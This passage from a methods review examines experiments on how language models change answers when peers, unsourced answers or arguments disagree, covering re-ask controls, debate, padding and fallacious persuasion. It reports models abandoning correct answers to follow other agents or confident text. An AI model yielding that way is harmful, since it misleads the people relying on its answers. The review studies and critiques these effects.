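The choice between raw and rescaled confidence greatly affects the ideal revision. If an adviser with 80% accuracy disagrees, a receiver that starts at 80% should fall to 50%, a drop of 30 points, while one that starts at 99% should fall only to 96%. Rescaling is reasonable if the aim is to measure how often the model is right, but using the raw figure could be justified when testing whether the model follows Bayes' rule given its own confidence.

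A model's stated probabilities depend on how the experimenter asks for them. Atwell and colleagues compared asking for a percentage once, asking for it five times with random sampling, and asking how many times out of ten the model would call the statement true. With no opinion in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's errors were 0.20, 0.25 and 0.42 respectively, and Phi-4's were 0.26, 0.27 and 0.51. Asking a model to predict its own answers evidently doesn't measure the same thing as asking for a probability.

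The estimated influence of other people changed too. The third party's opinion moved Mistral 7B by 0.26 in log-odds when the researchers asked once, but by only 0.03 when they asked five times. For Llama 3.2 1B, the effect went from slightly negative to 0.17. An experimenter who uses only one way of asking could therefore report an influence that would hardly appear with another.

#### Do "true" and "false" sum to one?

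If a claim must be either true or false, the probabilities that it is true and that it is false should sum to one. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested this in simulations where each agent sees a claim, its own previous probability and its neighbors' probabilities. They replaced the claim with its negation and every probability *p* with 1 − *p*. Both versions contain the same information, so the agent's two answers should sum to one.

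Across 2,304 agent states from a simulation using Qwen3-4B, the probabilities given to a claim and its opposite summed to 1.18 on average. For 48 real claims from fact-checking organizations, the average was 1.19. Individual sums differed from 1 by 0.33 on average, in either direction. An agent might give a claim 65% and its opposite 54%, so the experimenter can't tell whether its belief in the claim is 65% or 46%.

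Imel and Qi then tested Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B on 24 artificial cases with exactly two outcomes. All three models again failed to give probabilities that consistently summed to one, though many individual pairs did. Switching to the opposite claim changed the answers two to ten times as much as paraphrasing the same claim. Repeated sampling didn't solve the problem. With evidence in the prompt, Llama's average sum over 80 samples still differed from one by 0.17, and Qwen remained inconsistent even though it gave the same number all 80 times.

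The wording also affects how persuasive peers seem. On the real claims, switching from peers who all agreed with the agent to peers who all disagreed raised Qwen's probability by 38 points when the disagreeing peers supported the displayed claim, but lowered it by only 23 points when they opposed it. An experiment in which every peer affirms a claim could therefore overstate how far the model follows peers in general.

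Averaging the answer for a claim with one minus the answer for its opposite removes the inconsistency. In the example, it gives 55.5%. This reduced the average error across the two wordings for all three models, even after five rounds in which agents read one another's corrected answers. But in the last round, it had a lower error than the better original wording for only one model. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an agent that always answers 50% passes the test.

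#### When the likelihoods are wrong

A receiver with inaccurate likelihoods can still be perfectly coherent. Suppose it assigns equal probability to A and B, and estimates that its peer would choose B 90% of the time if B were right and 10% of the time if A were right. If the peer chooses B, the receiver gets a perfect score for coherence by raising its probability of B to 90%. But if the peer is right only 60% of the time, the probability should be 60%, so the receiver has moved 30 percentage points too far.

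The score can also penalize a good answer. If the receiver gives the same likelihoods but moves only to 60%, it reaches the right probability but has an error of 0.30. Its update may have used a better estimate of the peer than the one it stated, yet the score would count that update as irrational.

Small likelihoods are especially troublesome because Bayes' rule uses their ratio. Suppose X has a prior probability of 50% and the evidence has a 10% chance of appearing if X is true. If the model estimates a 2% chance of the evidence appearing when X is false, the posterior is 83%. If it estimates 5%, the posterior is 67%. This three-point difference moves the target by 16 points, so some of the large errors in BASIL may reflect rough likelihood estimates instead of poor updating.

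Atwell and colleagues partly address inaccurate beliefs by correcting the prior against known outcomes and adjusting the posterior to match. They have no correct values for the likelihoods, so they use the ones the model stated. The correction also multiplies the odds of both the stated and the Bayesian posterior by the same factor, so the gap between them in log-odds doesn't change. The error in percentage points can still fall, because the same gap in log-odds spans fewer percentage points near 0% or 100%.

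When the evidence comes from a peer, an experimenter can check the receiver's stated likelihoods directly by using questions with known answers. They count how often the peer chooses each option when that option is correct and when it is incorrect, then compare those frequencies with the receiver's estimates. This separates errors in the estimates from failures to update according to them.

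## Experiments that take the peer away

A simpler test than Bayes' rule is to have the receiver try again without peers and compare the result with its answer after hearing from a peer. If it would have changed its answer anyway, the peer didn't cause the change.

A language model starts each query afresh, so an experimenter can give it the same question and the same first answer twice, once with a peer's message and once without. This comparison can't be run on a single person, who can't forget the peer's answer. The query without a message is the re-ask control. An *unsourced-answer control* includes the peer's answer without attributing it to anyone.

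*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) uses a re-ask control to measure how far a model's numerical estimates drift without a peer. Each conversation presents a starting estimate as the model's own earlier reply. The next message either quotes another participant's estimate or, in the control, only asks the model to reconsider.

### Three second tries from the same first answer

Hao and colleagues used re-ask controls in debates among five copies of GPT-4o. They kept 1,040 MMLU-Pro questions on which the copies had disagreed, giving 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. For each pair they made three separate queries, all starting from the same first answer:

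- **Reflection** shows the agent its previous answer and asks it to reconsider.
- **Stance-only** adds the answers of the four peers.
- **Full reasoning** adds the peers' reasoning as well.

The rest of the prompt is identical and doesn't mention majorities or the peers' reliability.

Agents changed 36.98% of their answers after reflection, 46.85% after seeing stances and 50.56% after seeing reasoning. The rates were similar on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, at 39.24%, 46.48% and 51.05%. Without the reflection condition, an experimenter might have attributed every change in the other two conditions to peers.

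Hao and colleagues then sorted the pairs by comparing the three second answers:

| Category | What the agent did | Count | Eligible pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration instability | Changed its answer on reflection | 1,923 | 5,200 | 37.0% |
| Strict conformity | Kept its answer on reflection but moved to a peer's answer after seeing stances | 960 | 3,277 | 29.3% |
| Reasoning-only peer adoption | Kept its answer in both of those conditions but moved to a peer's answer after seeing reasoning | 487 | 2,183 | 22.3% |

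The last denominator follows from their other counts. Of the remaining 1,830 pairs, 1,687 never changed and 143 changed in some other way.

The 960 cases of strict conformity make up 29.3% of the answers that stayed the same after reflection, but only 18.5% of all pairs. Even the lower figure doesn't describe ordinary questions, because the copies had disagreed on only about a fifth of the original sample. The category includes corrections as well as new errors, and an agent may have been right to give weight to four peers, so it doesn't measure conformity in the strict sense of moving further than the evidence warrants.

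### What a single re-ask can miss

Subtracting the reflection rate from the stance-only rate gives a peer effect of 9.9 percentage points, about half the 18.5% that count as strict conformity. The peer effect is smaller mainly because the calculation also subtracts answers that changed only when peers were absent. Hao and colleagues' counts imply that 1,094 answers changed with stances but not on reflection, while 581 changed on reflection but not with stances. The difference of 513 answers accounts for the 9.9 points.

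If stances had no effect and every second answer were an independent draw, those two groups would be about the same size. The surplus of 513 is therefore good evidence that the stances changed answers, but it doesn't show that they caused all 960 cases of strict conformity.

Suppose an agent whose first answer was A keeps A on 60% of second tries and switches to B on 40%, whether or not it sees peers. It will keep A on reflection and choose B in the stance-only condition 24% of the time. If at least one peer had answered B, each of these cases counts as strict conformity. The strict-conformity rate, as a share of the cases where the agent keeps A on reflection, would be 40% even though the agent ignores its peers.

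Requiring the new answer to match a peer's does little to rule out random changes, because the peers are copies of the receiver and tend to give the answers it might give itself. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that one reflection query can miss some peer adoption when answers vary at random, but the same randomness can also create apparent adoption. A second reflection query would help measure this effect by showing how many of the "stable" answers change again without peers.

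The 9.9 points could also understate the stances' influence. Some of the 581 answers that changed only on reflection may have stayed the same in the other condition because a peer agreed with them. Subtraction gives only the net effect, so any answers that stances held steady offset those they changed.

### Re-asking has effects of its own

The wording of the second request matters too. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions three times with the same prompt, and pairs of answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time. They then showed the model each of its answers, without the reasoning, and asked again. It changed 8.8% of them when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider" it. If a study asked the receiver to reconsider only when peers were present, about eight percentage points of the change attributed to peers would come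 from the instruction.

The lower rate, 8.8%, is also well below the 22.4% disagreement between fresh answers. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models tend to keep their own earlier answer when it is visible. A re-ask control should therefore show the first answer if the peer condition does.

The differences between models are even larger. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers on reflection and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. When Qwen3-Plus saw its peers' stances, it changed only 47.83%. Subtracting its reflection rate gives a peer effect of −26 points, which doesn't show that the model ignored its peers. Of the answers it kept on reflection, about 39% moved to a peer's answer, compared with about 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Hao and colleagues suggest that peers' answers may limit how much an unstable model's responses vary. However, one reflection query is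 a poor guide to what such an unstable model would have done without peers, so random variation may account for much of the 39%.

### Better individual answers, the same group vote

With the reflection control as the baseline, full-reasoning debate also gave GPT-4o no net gain in majority-vote accuracy. Debate and reflection alone each raised accuracy over all 4,900 questions from 76.22% to 77.35%. Compared with reflection, full-reasoning debate corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong. Sharing stances without reasoning gave 77.18%.

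On the disagreement questions, individual agents were somewhat more accurate after full reasoning (45.87%) than after reflection (42.17%). That gain needn't improve the vote, because a dissenter who joins a correct majority raises the average without changing the group's answer. For these copies of GPT-4o, full-reasoning debate used 57% more tokens than reflection with no measurable gain in group accuracy.

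### Keeping the answer but removing the speaker

A re-ask control removes both the peer and its answer, so it can't show which of them mattered. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested the two separately. It used six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions came from seven sets covering science, common misconceptions and reasoning.

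The researchers first measured the probability that each model gave to every option. They then showed the model its first answer and six lines of text. In the main test, all six lines named the wrong option to which the model had given the highest probability. The table gives the harmful revision rate.

| What the receiver saw before answering again | Harmful revision rate |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
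| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| Six lines naming an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| "The answer is X", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same line from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Hedged opinions from named people, such as Alice and Bob | 66.8% |
| The same line from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The unsourced answer had most of the expert panel's effect. Numbering the speakers lowered the average rate, and giving them names and more natural remarks only brought it back to the unsourced level. Numbering did raise the rate in two of the six models, from 69% to 78% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 42% to 49% in Gemma-2-9B. It lowered the rate in the other four, with the largest fall in Qwen2.5-7B, from 92% to 61%.

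Hu and Qu treat the unsourced rate as a floor and attribute the further 12.9 points from the expert panel to the source. That difference fairly describes what the panel adds to a bare answer, but it may understate how much the panel matters, because a model that would follow the experts and would also follow the bare answer contributes nothing to it.

#### The nonexistent option

For a question with options A to D, the nonexistent-option test asserted "E". The rate was 15.2%, slightly below the rate for neutral reminders, so six confident lines don't disrupt the receiver much unless they name a real option.

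The test is less informative about copying, because the measurement keeps only the probabilities of the question's actual options. If those options are A to D, a model about to answer "E" would be scored on whichever of the four it gives the highest probability, which may well be its original answer.

A further test with the options hidden makes letter copying a less likely explanation. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote free-form answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether they matched the correct one. The harmful revision rate was 75.4% when the models were shown an unsourced answer. But it was about 49% when they were simply asked again, so the unsourced answer added only 26.5 points.

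The bare lines also seem to make receivers' answers somewhat less stable. Even when all six lines gave the right answer, models abandoned 25.7% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% on a plain re-ask. But models also corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers, so the lines mostly pulled them toward whatever answer the lines gave.

#### One line repeated or several speakers

Hu and Qu also varied the number of lines, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two of the question sets. In one version, the same unsourced line appeared several times. In the other, each line came from a different named speaker.

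| Number of lines asserting the wrong answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful revision, same unsourced line | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| Harmful revision, different named speakers | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

A single unsourced line changed more answers than any number of named speakers. Repeating the line made it less persuasive, which doesn't support Hu and Qu's suggestion that models may treat repeated assertions as independent evidence. Under Bayes' rule, exact copies should leave the rate of changed answers the same. The results for named speakers come closer to what independent sources should produce, since a second speaker raised the rate by 16 points, but going from three speakers to six lowered it.

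Six agreeing messages in a prompt may have less effect than one confident sentence with no attribution, so the number of agreeing peers is a poor measure of the pressure on the receiving model.

### Is an answer without a speaker still evidence?

The unsourced result may mean that the receiver isn't changing its answer because of social influence. If it abandons its answer just as readily when no one has disagreed with it, a benchmark that reports conformity may mostly measure how easily an answer in the prompt influences the model.

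On another reading, the bare text still counts as evidence. A line that states the answer to a question usually comes from a source such as an answer key or an earlier solver. If the receiver assumes that this unknown source is usually right, it has reason to move toward the answer. Removing the speaker's name may even strengthen the evidence, because "Person 3" is explicitly a stranger, while an unattributed line could come from someone who knows the answer. Hu and Qu favor a version of this reading, in which the context matters because it affects how much the answer looks like evidence.

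One experiment varied the source label placed before six identical lines. It used the same two models and question sets as the repetition test. The harmful revision rate was 97.0% with no label, 91.5% for "a person", 98.7% for "an expert" and 98.9% for "a retrieved reference". Calling the lines an "unrelated random string" reduced the rate to 52.0%.

The drop supports the evidence reading, but the remaining 52% doesn't fit it well. Random text contains no information about the answer, so the rate should have fallen to around 7.5% to 11.3%, the range for these models when no answer was asserted. Perhaps the models didn't treat the text as random despite the label, since "The answer is B" doesn't look like a random string. Or perhaps seeing an answer makes them more likely to choose it, even when they have no reason to think it's correct.

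The percentages in these tests also depend heavily on the format. Six unlabeled lines gave 97.0% in this test but 74.7% in the repetition test, so it is safer to compare results within a test than between tests.

#### A control that would separate the readings

A better control would involve no peer, keep the wording fixed, and change how the answer was chosen. In one condition, the experimenter would tell the receiver that a program had picked the option at random without seeing the question. In another, the option would come from an answer-checking program that is right on 90% of such questions.

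A receiver that uses the text as evidence should ignore the random option and move strongly toward the reliable one. If it moves about equally in both cases, it isn't using the text as evidence. The experimenter should actually draw the first option at random and ask the receiver how the option was chosen, to check that it understood.

Experiments on *anchoring*, in which a number shown beforehand influences an estimate, suggest that the result would vary by model. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) compares numbers described as random with numbers described as informative. On an index where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the estimates followed the number completely, the effect of irrelevant numbers was about 0.95 for Qwen3 and 0.04 for gpt-oss. The paper notes that a model that knows the answer may rightly ignore an inaccurate number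 even if its source is informative. The control would therefore work best on questions where the receiver is unsure.

Uncertainty alone doesn't separate the readings, however. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B ignored the number on general-knowledge questions but gave answers very close to it on questions about invented quantities. The paper notes that this may be rational, because the number was the only information the model had. Telling the model explicitly that the number was random would remove that justification.

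To test for social influence as well, the experimenter would need to include a speaker again. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), the receiver decides which fruit to display in a room after hearing from peers who either have seen the room and recorded its wall color and lighting, or have not. This manipulation could be applied to questions with known answers and combined with the random-option control. A receiver that followed peers who had no relevant information, but ignored an unsourced option chosen at random, would be responding to the speakers in a way that evidence can't explain.

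### Replacing the peers' reasoning with unrelated text

Peers in a debate add much more than six short lines, and the length of that text might affect the receiver. *The Cost of Consensus*, by Blaž Bertalanič and Carolina Fortuna, includes a control for this. Teams of ten copies of a model answered over three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent read the reasoning and answers of its nine peers. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it read reasoning that peers had written about different problems.

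The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school mathematics problems with larger ones, and from five difficult subjects in the MMLU benchmark. The table shows the accuracy of the team's vote after the third round.

| | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
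| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU subjects | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU subjects | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU subjects | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate did worse than self-correction in all six rows, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. A single Qwen agent solved 25.6% of the GSM-Hard problems on its first try, so without controls, debate would have appeared to raise accuracy by 33 points.

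In the worst result, Ministral lost 28 points on GSM-Hard when it debated instead of correcting itself. It still lost 17 points when the added reasoning concerned other problems, so much of the harm seems to come from giving the model a lot of extra text rather than from its peers' wrong answers.

On GSM-Hard, relevant peer messages made Qwen agents agree more without making them noticeably more likely to abandon correct answers in the last revision. The average share of agents giving the team's most common answer was 83.5% in debate, compared with 73.0% in self-correction and 71.4% after unrelated reasoning. In the last revision, agents abandoned 6.9% of their correct answers in debate, 6.2% in self-correction and 7.1% after unrelated reasoning. These rates may miss a larger effect when agents first read their peers' messages.

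The control also provides some evidence against simple copying. On the four-option MMLU questions, agents that read peers' reasoning about unrelated questions chose the most common letter among those peers 24% to 25% of the time, as expected by chance. In debate, the figure was 70% to 86%, although this includes agents that already held the majority's answer. An answer letter evidently has little influence on agents when it clearly belongs to another question.

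Bertalanič and Fortuna call the unrelated reasoning "noise", but it is coherent text and may contain useful methods. They suggest this could partly explain why Qwen did better on GSM-Hard with the unrelated reasoning than with debate. Random or shuffled words would be a stricter test of the effect of length.

Longer prompts can also lead to longer replies, which a token limit can cut off. With replies limited to 350 tokens, 82% of Ministral's final-round answers in MMLU debates were unreadable, mostly because the reply ended before the answer. At that limit, debate trailed self-correction by 26 points. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced the gap to about 3 points.

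Some smaller tests were more favorable to debate. On 100 MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B with explicit reasoning scored 90% after debate and 87% after self-correction. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62% after debate on GSM-Hard and 50% after self-correction, but the same team did worse in debate on the MMLU subjects.

### Measuring a shift in probability instead of a flip

Comparing single answers makes it hard to tell influence from chance. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, instead ask the receiver the same question ten times before and ten times after it sees a peer that disagrees. The shift toward the peer's answer *y* is

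shift = share of *y* after the peer's message − share of *y* alone.

If a receiver calls a sentence sarcastic in two of ten tries on its own, and in nine of ten after a peer argues that it is, the shift is 0.7. The researchers average positive shifts into an *influence score* and count negative ones separately as *backfiring*, in which the receiver becomes more likely to give its original answer.

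The experiments tested seven open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on three tasks with two possible answers: detecting sarcasm, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions. Most influence scores were above 0.5. The scores varied more with the receiver than with the peer, and small peers were often as persuasive as large ones from the same family.

A receiver's consistency when alone didn't predict its resistance to influence. Gemma-3-27B gave the same label all ten times for about 98% of the sarcasm texts, but its average influence score as a receiver was 0.89. Its consistency may have reflected a fixed bias rather than knowledge. It gave one particular label to 92% of the texts every time, although the correct labels were split about evenly between the two. A model can repeat a biased guess ten times and then readily abandon it.

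The method's main weakness is that its baseline consists of ten initial answers rather than second tries without a peer, so the shift includes any effect of asking the receiver to reconsider. The first prompt also includes a request for an explanation, while the second is for a label only. Laustsen and colleagues found almost no change on the sarcasm texts when the peer *agreed* with the receiver, which suggests that asking again had little effect on its own. But the peer's agreement may have kept the answers from changing. Asking the receiver again ten times without a peer would settle this.

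Random variation can also inflate the scores. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou warn that measures based on sampled answers can differ from zero even when the model's underlying probabilities haven't changed. If a receiver ignores its peer and chooses each of two labels half the time, the share of answers giving a particular label will differ by about 0.18 on average between two sets of ten. Because Laustsen and colleagues tally increases and decreases separately, these chance differences don't cancel out. Most models rarely gave mixed answers, but the scoring gives equal weight to each combination of consistent and mixed answers, so the rare mixed cases can have a large effect on the total.

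Removing the receiver's own first answer from the prompt left Llama-3.3-70B's influence score at 0.53 when it faced Qwen2.5-72B. With the roles reversed, the same change raised Qwen's score from 0.13 to 0.76 and almost eliminated its backfiring. Removing both models' explanations but keeping their labels also raised Qwen's score, to 0.53. Qwen's apparent resistance on this task therefore depended heavily on having its own earlier answer and explanation in the prompt.

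## Experiments that change the argument and keep the answer fixed

Both the answer and the reasons in a peer's message can influence a receiver. An experimenter can separate the two effects by changing the reasons while keeping the answer fixed. A receiver that treats the message as evidence should then revise its belief more for a sound argument than for an empty or flawed one. If it revises its belief equally for all of them, it isn't using the reasons.

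### One wrong answer presented in four ways

Hao and colleagues gave a receiver one peer, which always named the same wrong option, and varied the rest of the message. The peer gave either:

- the bare answer;
- the answer with an assertion that it was correct;
- the answer with generic text that would suit any question, such as "This option fits the overall context of the question"; or
- the answer with a plausible but wrong argument about that particular question, written by GPT-5.4.

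The prompt also presented the right answer as the receiver's own earlier choice, followed by a request to answer again. The table shows how often each receiver adopted the peer's wrong answer in 500 cases per condition.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion of correctness | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
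| Specific wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A specific wrong argument led all three models to adopt the answer 9 to 25 percentage points more often than generic text did. Compared with a plain assertion, generic text raised adoption by 13 points in GPT-4o, lowered it by 12 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and made no clear difference in Qwen3-Plus.

We should expect the drop in DeepSeek-V4-Flash from a receiver that evaluates arguments, since an empty argument can justify a smaller revision than giving no argument would. GPT-4o seems instead to have given some credit to text that merely looked like reasoning, but that effect was not stable. In two further versions with different prompts and materials, generic text raised GPT-4o's adoption by only about two points, while the specific argument added another 12 and 22 points. It is safer to conclude that empty reasoning never made GPT-4o more cautious.

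The percentages don't describe ordinary debates, because the cases come from 100 questions chosen from 126 on which GPT-4o appeared to have abandoned a right answer after reading its peers' reasoning. This selection raises GPT-4o's rates and makes it look worse relative to the other two models, whose weaknesses weren't used to choose questions.

Another problem is that the displayed "earlier choice" matched GPT-4o's real first answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. In 193 of the others, GPT-4o had originally chosen the peer's wrong option, so some apparent adoptions were returns to its own first answer. Length also varied with content. The generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the specific argument was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text.

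The experiment has no sound arguments either, because every message supports a wrong answer. It therefore can't show whether a receiver would have revised its belief more after a good argument than after a plausible bad one.

Hao and colleagues' debates among copies of GPT-4o partly fill this gap, because real peers argued for both right and wrong answers. The researchers looked at agents that had kept their answer when asked to reconsider alone, and adjusted for how many peers already agreed with each one. When peers gave their reasoning as well as their stances, harmful adoption rose from about 24% to 32%, and beneficial adoption rose from 33% to 40% where at least one peer was right. The reasoning made agents more willing to follow their peers, but hardly better at choosing which peers to follow. Agents that were right but had no peer on their side abandoned their answer 68% of the time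 when they saw only stances, and 96% of the time when they also saw reasoning.

### Length without content

Longer messages tend to contain more reasons, so a test of arguments has to rule out length as the cause of a changed answer. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to talk a receiver out of a correct answer on the MMLU benchmark. Some persuaders were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before their message. The researchers either attached this chain of thought to the message or replaced it with something else.

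| Text attached to the persuasive message | Receiver adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| One concluding sentence, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Padding produced about four fifths of the gain that real reasoning did, so most of that gain doesn't require the receiver to follow the reasoning. Content still mattered when the attachment was another model's reasoning about the same question. That made the message less persuasive than attaching nothing, probably because the reasoning often conflicted with the message's conclusion.

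These results concern text added to a message that already argued for the wrong answer, so they don't show that padding alone persuades. Length may matter less in other settings. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people and models rated how plausible an answer was before and after reading a rationale, and the rationale's length was only weakly related to the ratings.

### How much of a message's effect comes from its reasons?

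Batra and colleagues worked in the other direction, starting with real debate messages and removing parts. They used first-round messages where at least one peer disagreed with the receiver, and prepared four versions: the full message, only the line stating the final answer, everything except that line, and no peer message. Before the receiver wrote any reasoning of its own, they measured

*m* = log *P*(peer's answer) − log *P*(receiver's previous answer).

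The effect of a version, Δ, is the value of *m* with that version minus its value with no peer message. The *reasoning share* compares the two parts:

reasoning share = Δ<sub>reasoning</sub> / (Δ<sub>answer</sub> + Δ<sub>reasoning</sub>).

| Qwen3.5-9B, change in log-odds | All questions | Knowledge | Safety | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full message | 1.95 | 2.86 | 1.23 | 1.97 |
| Answer only | 0.59 | 1.01 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
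| Reasoning only | 1.31 | 1.93 | 0.66 | 1.39 |
| Reasoning share | 69% | 66% | 72% | 70% |

Across all questions, the peer's answer alone multiplied the odds of that answer by 1.8, the reasoning alone by 3.7, and the full message by 7. Gemma-4-E4B moved much further, with a full effect of 5.23 and a reasoning share of 60%. On values questions, the reasoning share was 68% for Gemma and 66% for Llama-3.1-8B.

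The share is easiest to interpret when the two parts add up to the full effect, as they nearly do for Qwen. They fall short of it by 0.69 for Llama, and exceed it for Gemma by 0.43 overall and by 1.77 on knowledge questions. For Llama and Gemma, the share compares the strength of two separate messages rather than dividing up the effect of the full message.

Removing the final line also doesn't necessarily hide the peer's answer. If a worked solution ends by calculating 14, the answer is still visible without a line repeating it. The reasoning-only version can therefore contain both the argument and the stance, which would help explain why Gemma's two parts add up to too much.

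Comparing the full message with the bare answer avoids this problem, because the receiver knows the peer's answer in both cases. Adding the reasoning to the answer raised the effect on Qwen by 1.36, or 70% of the total. However, this doesn't show that Qwen responded to the quality of the argument, because the averages combine good and bad reasoning and the full message is also longer.

### Arguments for right and wrong answers

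*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of whether bad arguments persuade models, and is now mainly of historical interest. A persuader debated controversial claims with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and in one condition another model rewrote its arguments to include fallacies. The fallacies raised the persuader's success rate from 29% to 37% against GPT-3.5 and from 37% to 67% against GPT-4. These are relative increases of 28% and 81%, which don't match the 41% and 69% in the paper's abstract. The claims had no correct answers, and the permitted fallacies included false information, which the model being persuaded may have had no way to check.

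In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) used yes-or-no questions about medicine, science or law with known answers, each paired with an excerpt meant to settle it. GPT-4o-mini used the same excerpt to write a short argument for each answer, and the receiver saw the argument for the answer it hadn't given.

On about 250 questions, Claude Sonnet 4 switched to the right answer in 57.7% of the cases where the argument supported it, and to the wrong answer in 24.7% of the cases where the argument supported that. The rates for GPT-4o-mini were 66.7% and 28.1%. The rates for right answers are rough because Claude Sonnet 4 started out wrong on only 26 questions and GPT-4o-mini on only 21.

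Both models thus followed arguments for right answers more than twice as often as arguments for wrong ones, but the arguments may not be the reason. A receiver tends to have less support for its wrong answers, so it should give them up more readily whatever the peer writes. In Tang and Lin's larger test with bare answers, most of the proprietary models abandoned wrong answers 1.1 to 2.9 times as often as right ones. With arguments, the ratio was about 2.4 for both models, which is within that range, so there is no clear sign that the arguments made them more discerning. The researchers also did not establish that each argument for a right answer was sound.

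Telling receivers to change their answer only if the excerpt supported the change worked much better against bare answers than against arguments. With bare answers, the instruction cut harmful flips from 171 to 76 across three models. With arguments, it reduced Claude Sonnet 4's harmful revision rate only from 24.7% to 20.2%. An argument includes a reading of the excerpt that appears to support the change, so a receiver may treat the instruction's condition as met.

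In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took their arguments from models that had independently reached a different answer, instead of asking a model to defend an assigned one. Eight receivers saw the other model's full reasoning, about half of its sentences, or only its answer, presented as a challenge from a user. The receivers had been right on roughly half the questions. They tended to accept a challenge more often when it included reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. Casual remarks with little justification also persuaded them more than formal critiques did.

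#### The same argument from a different speaker

Tang and Lin also kept the argument's wording the same and changed only its stated source. Attributing it to an assistant specialized in the subject, rather than an anonymous one, raised the flip rate by 4 to 6 points in GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the average increase was 2 points.

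A small increase is compatible with Bayes' rule if the receiver can't fully check the argument, since a specialist is more likely to be right about the part it can't check. The result of Batra and colleagues' relabeling test is harder to justify. They presented a peer's response as the receiver's own previous response, and the receiver's own as the peer's. Relabeling alone moved log-odds toward the text marked as the receiver's own by 0.75 in Qwen, 1.09 in Llama and 1.30 in Gemma. For Qwen, the shift is more than half as large as the effect of a peer's reasoning.

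### Models and people reading the same arguments

People are also persuaded by bad arguments, so it helps to know whether models respond to arguments as people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users explain an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters mark the replies that change their minds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but the poster had marked only one of them. Eight models then played the poster and judged whether each reply changed their view.

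The models matched the posters' reactions only 54% to 59% of the time, when a coin toss would match 50%. GPT-5.5 did best and GPT-4o-mini worst. The models made very different kinds of mistakes, as two of them show:

| | Accepted replies that had persuaded the poster | Accepted replies that had not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% |

Gemini accepted most replies and GLM rejected most, but both were only about ten percentage points more likely to accept a reply that had persuaded a person than one that hadn't. A test using only bad arguments would have made GLM look like the better judge, when it was mostly harder to persuade.

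Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. But people were persuaded more by replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post, while models were persuaded more by replies with similar vocabulary. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, though there were only about 60 such replies.

The role assigned to a model mattered far more than these cues. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became harder to persuade. Gemini's acceptance rate fell from about 80% to 20% on the same arguments, while its agreement with people hardly changed.

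The posters' reactions are not a standard of good reasoning, because a poster may accept a weak argument or may already have been persuaded by another reply. The models also knew nothing about the posters beyond what the posters had written. The comparison therefore shows that models are poor stand-ins for these readers, but not that they are worse at evaluating arguments.

### A design that separates validity from correctness

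None of these experiments fully separates the quality of an argument from the correctness of its answer. Doing so requires good and bad arguments for both right and wrong answers. An argument for a wrong answer can be *valid*, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, but at least one premise must then be false. It therefore can't be *sound*, which requires both validity and true premises.

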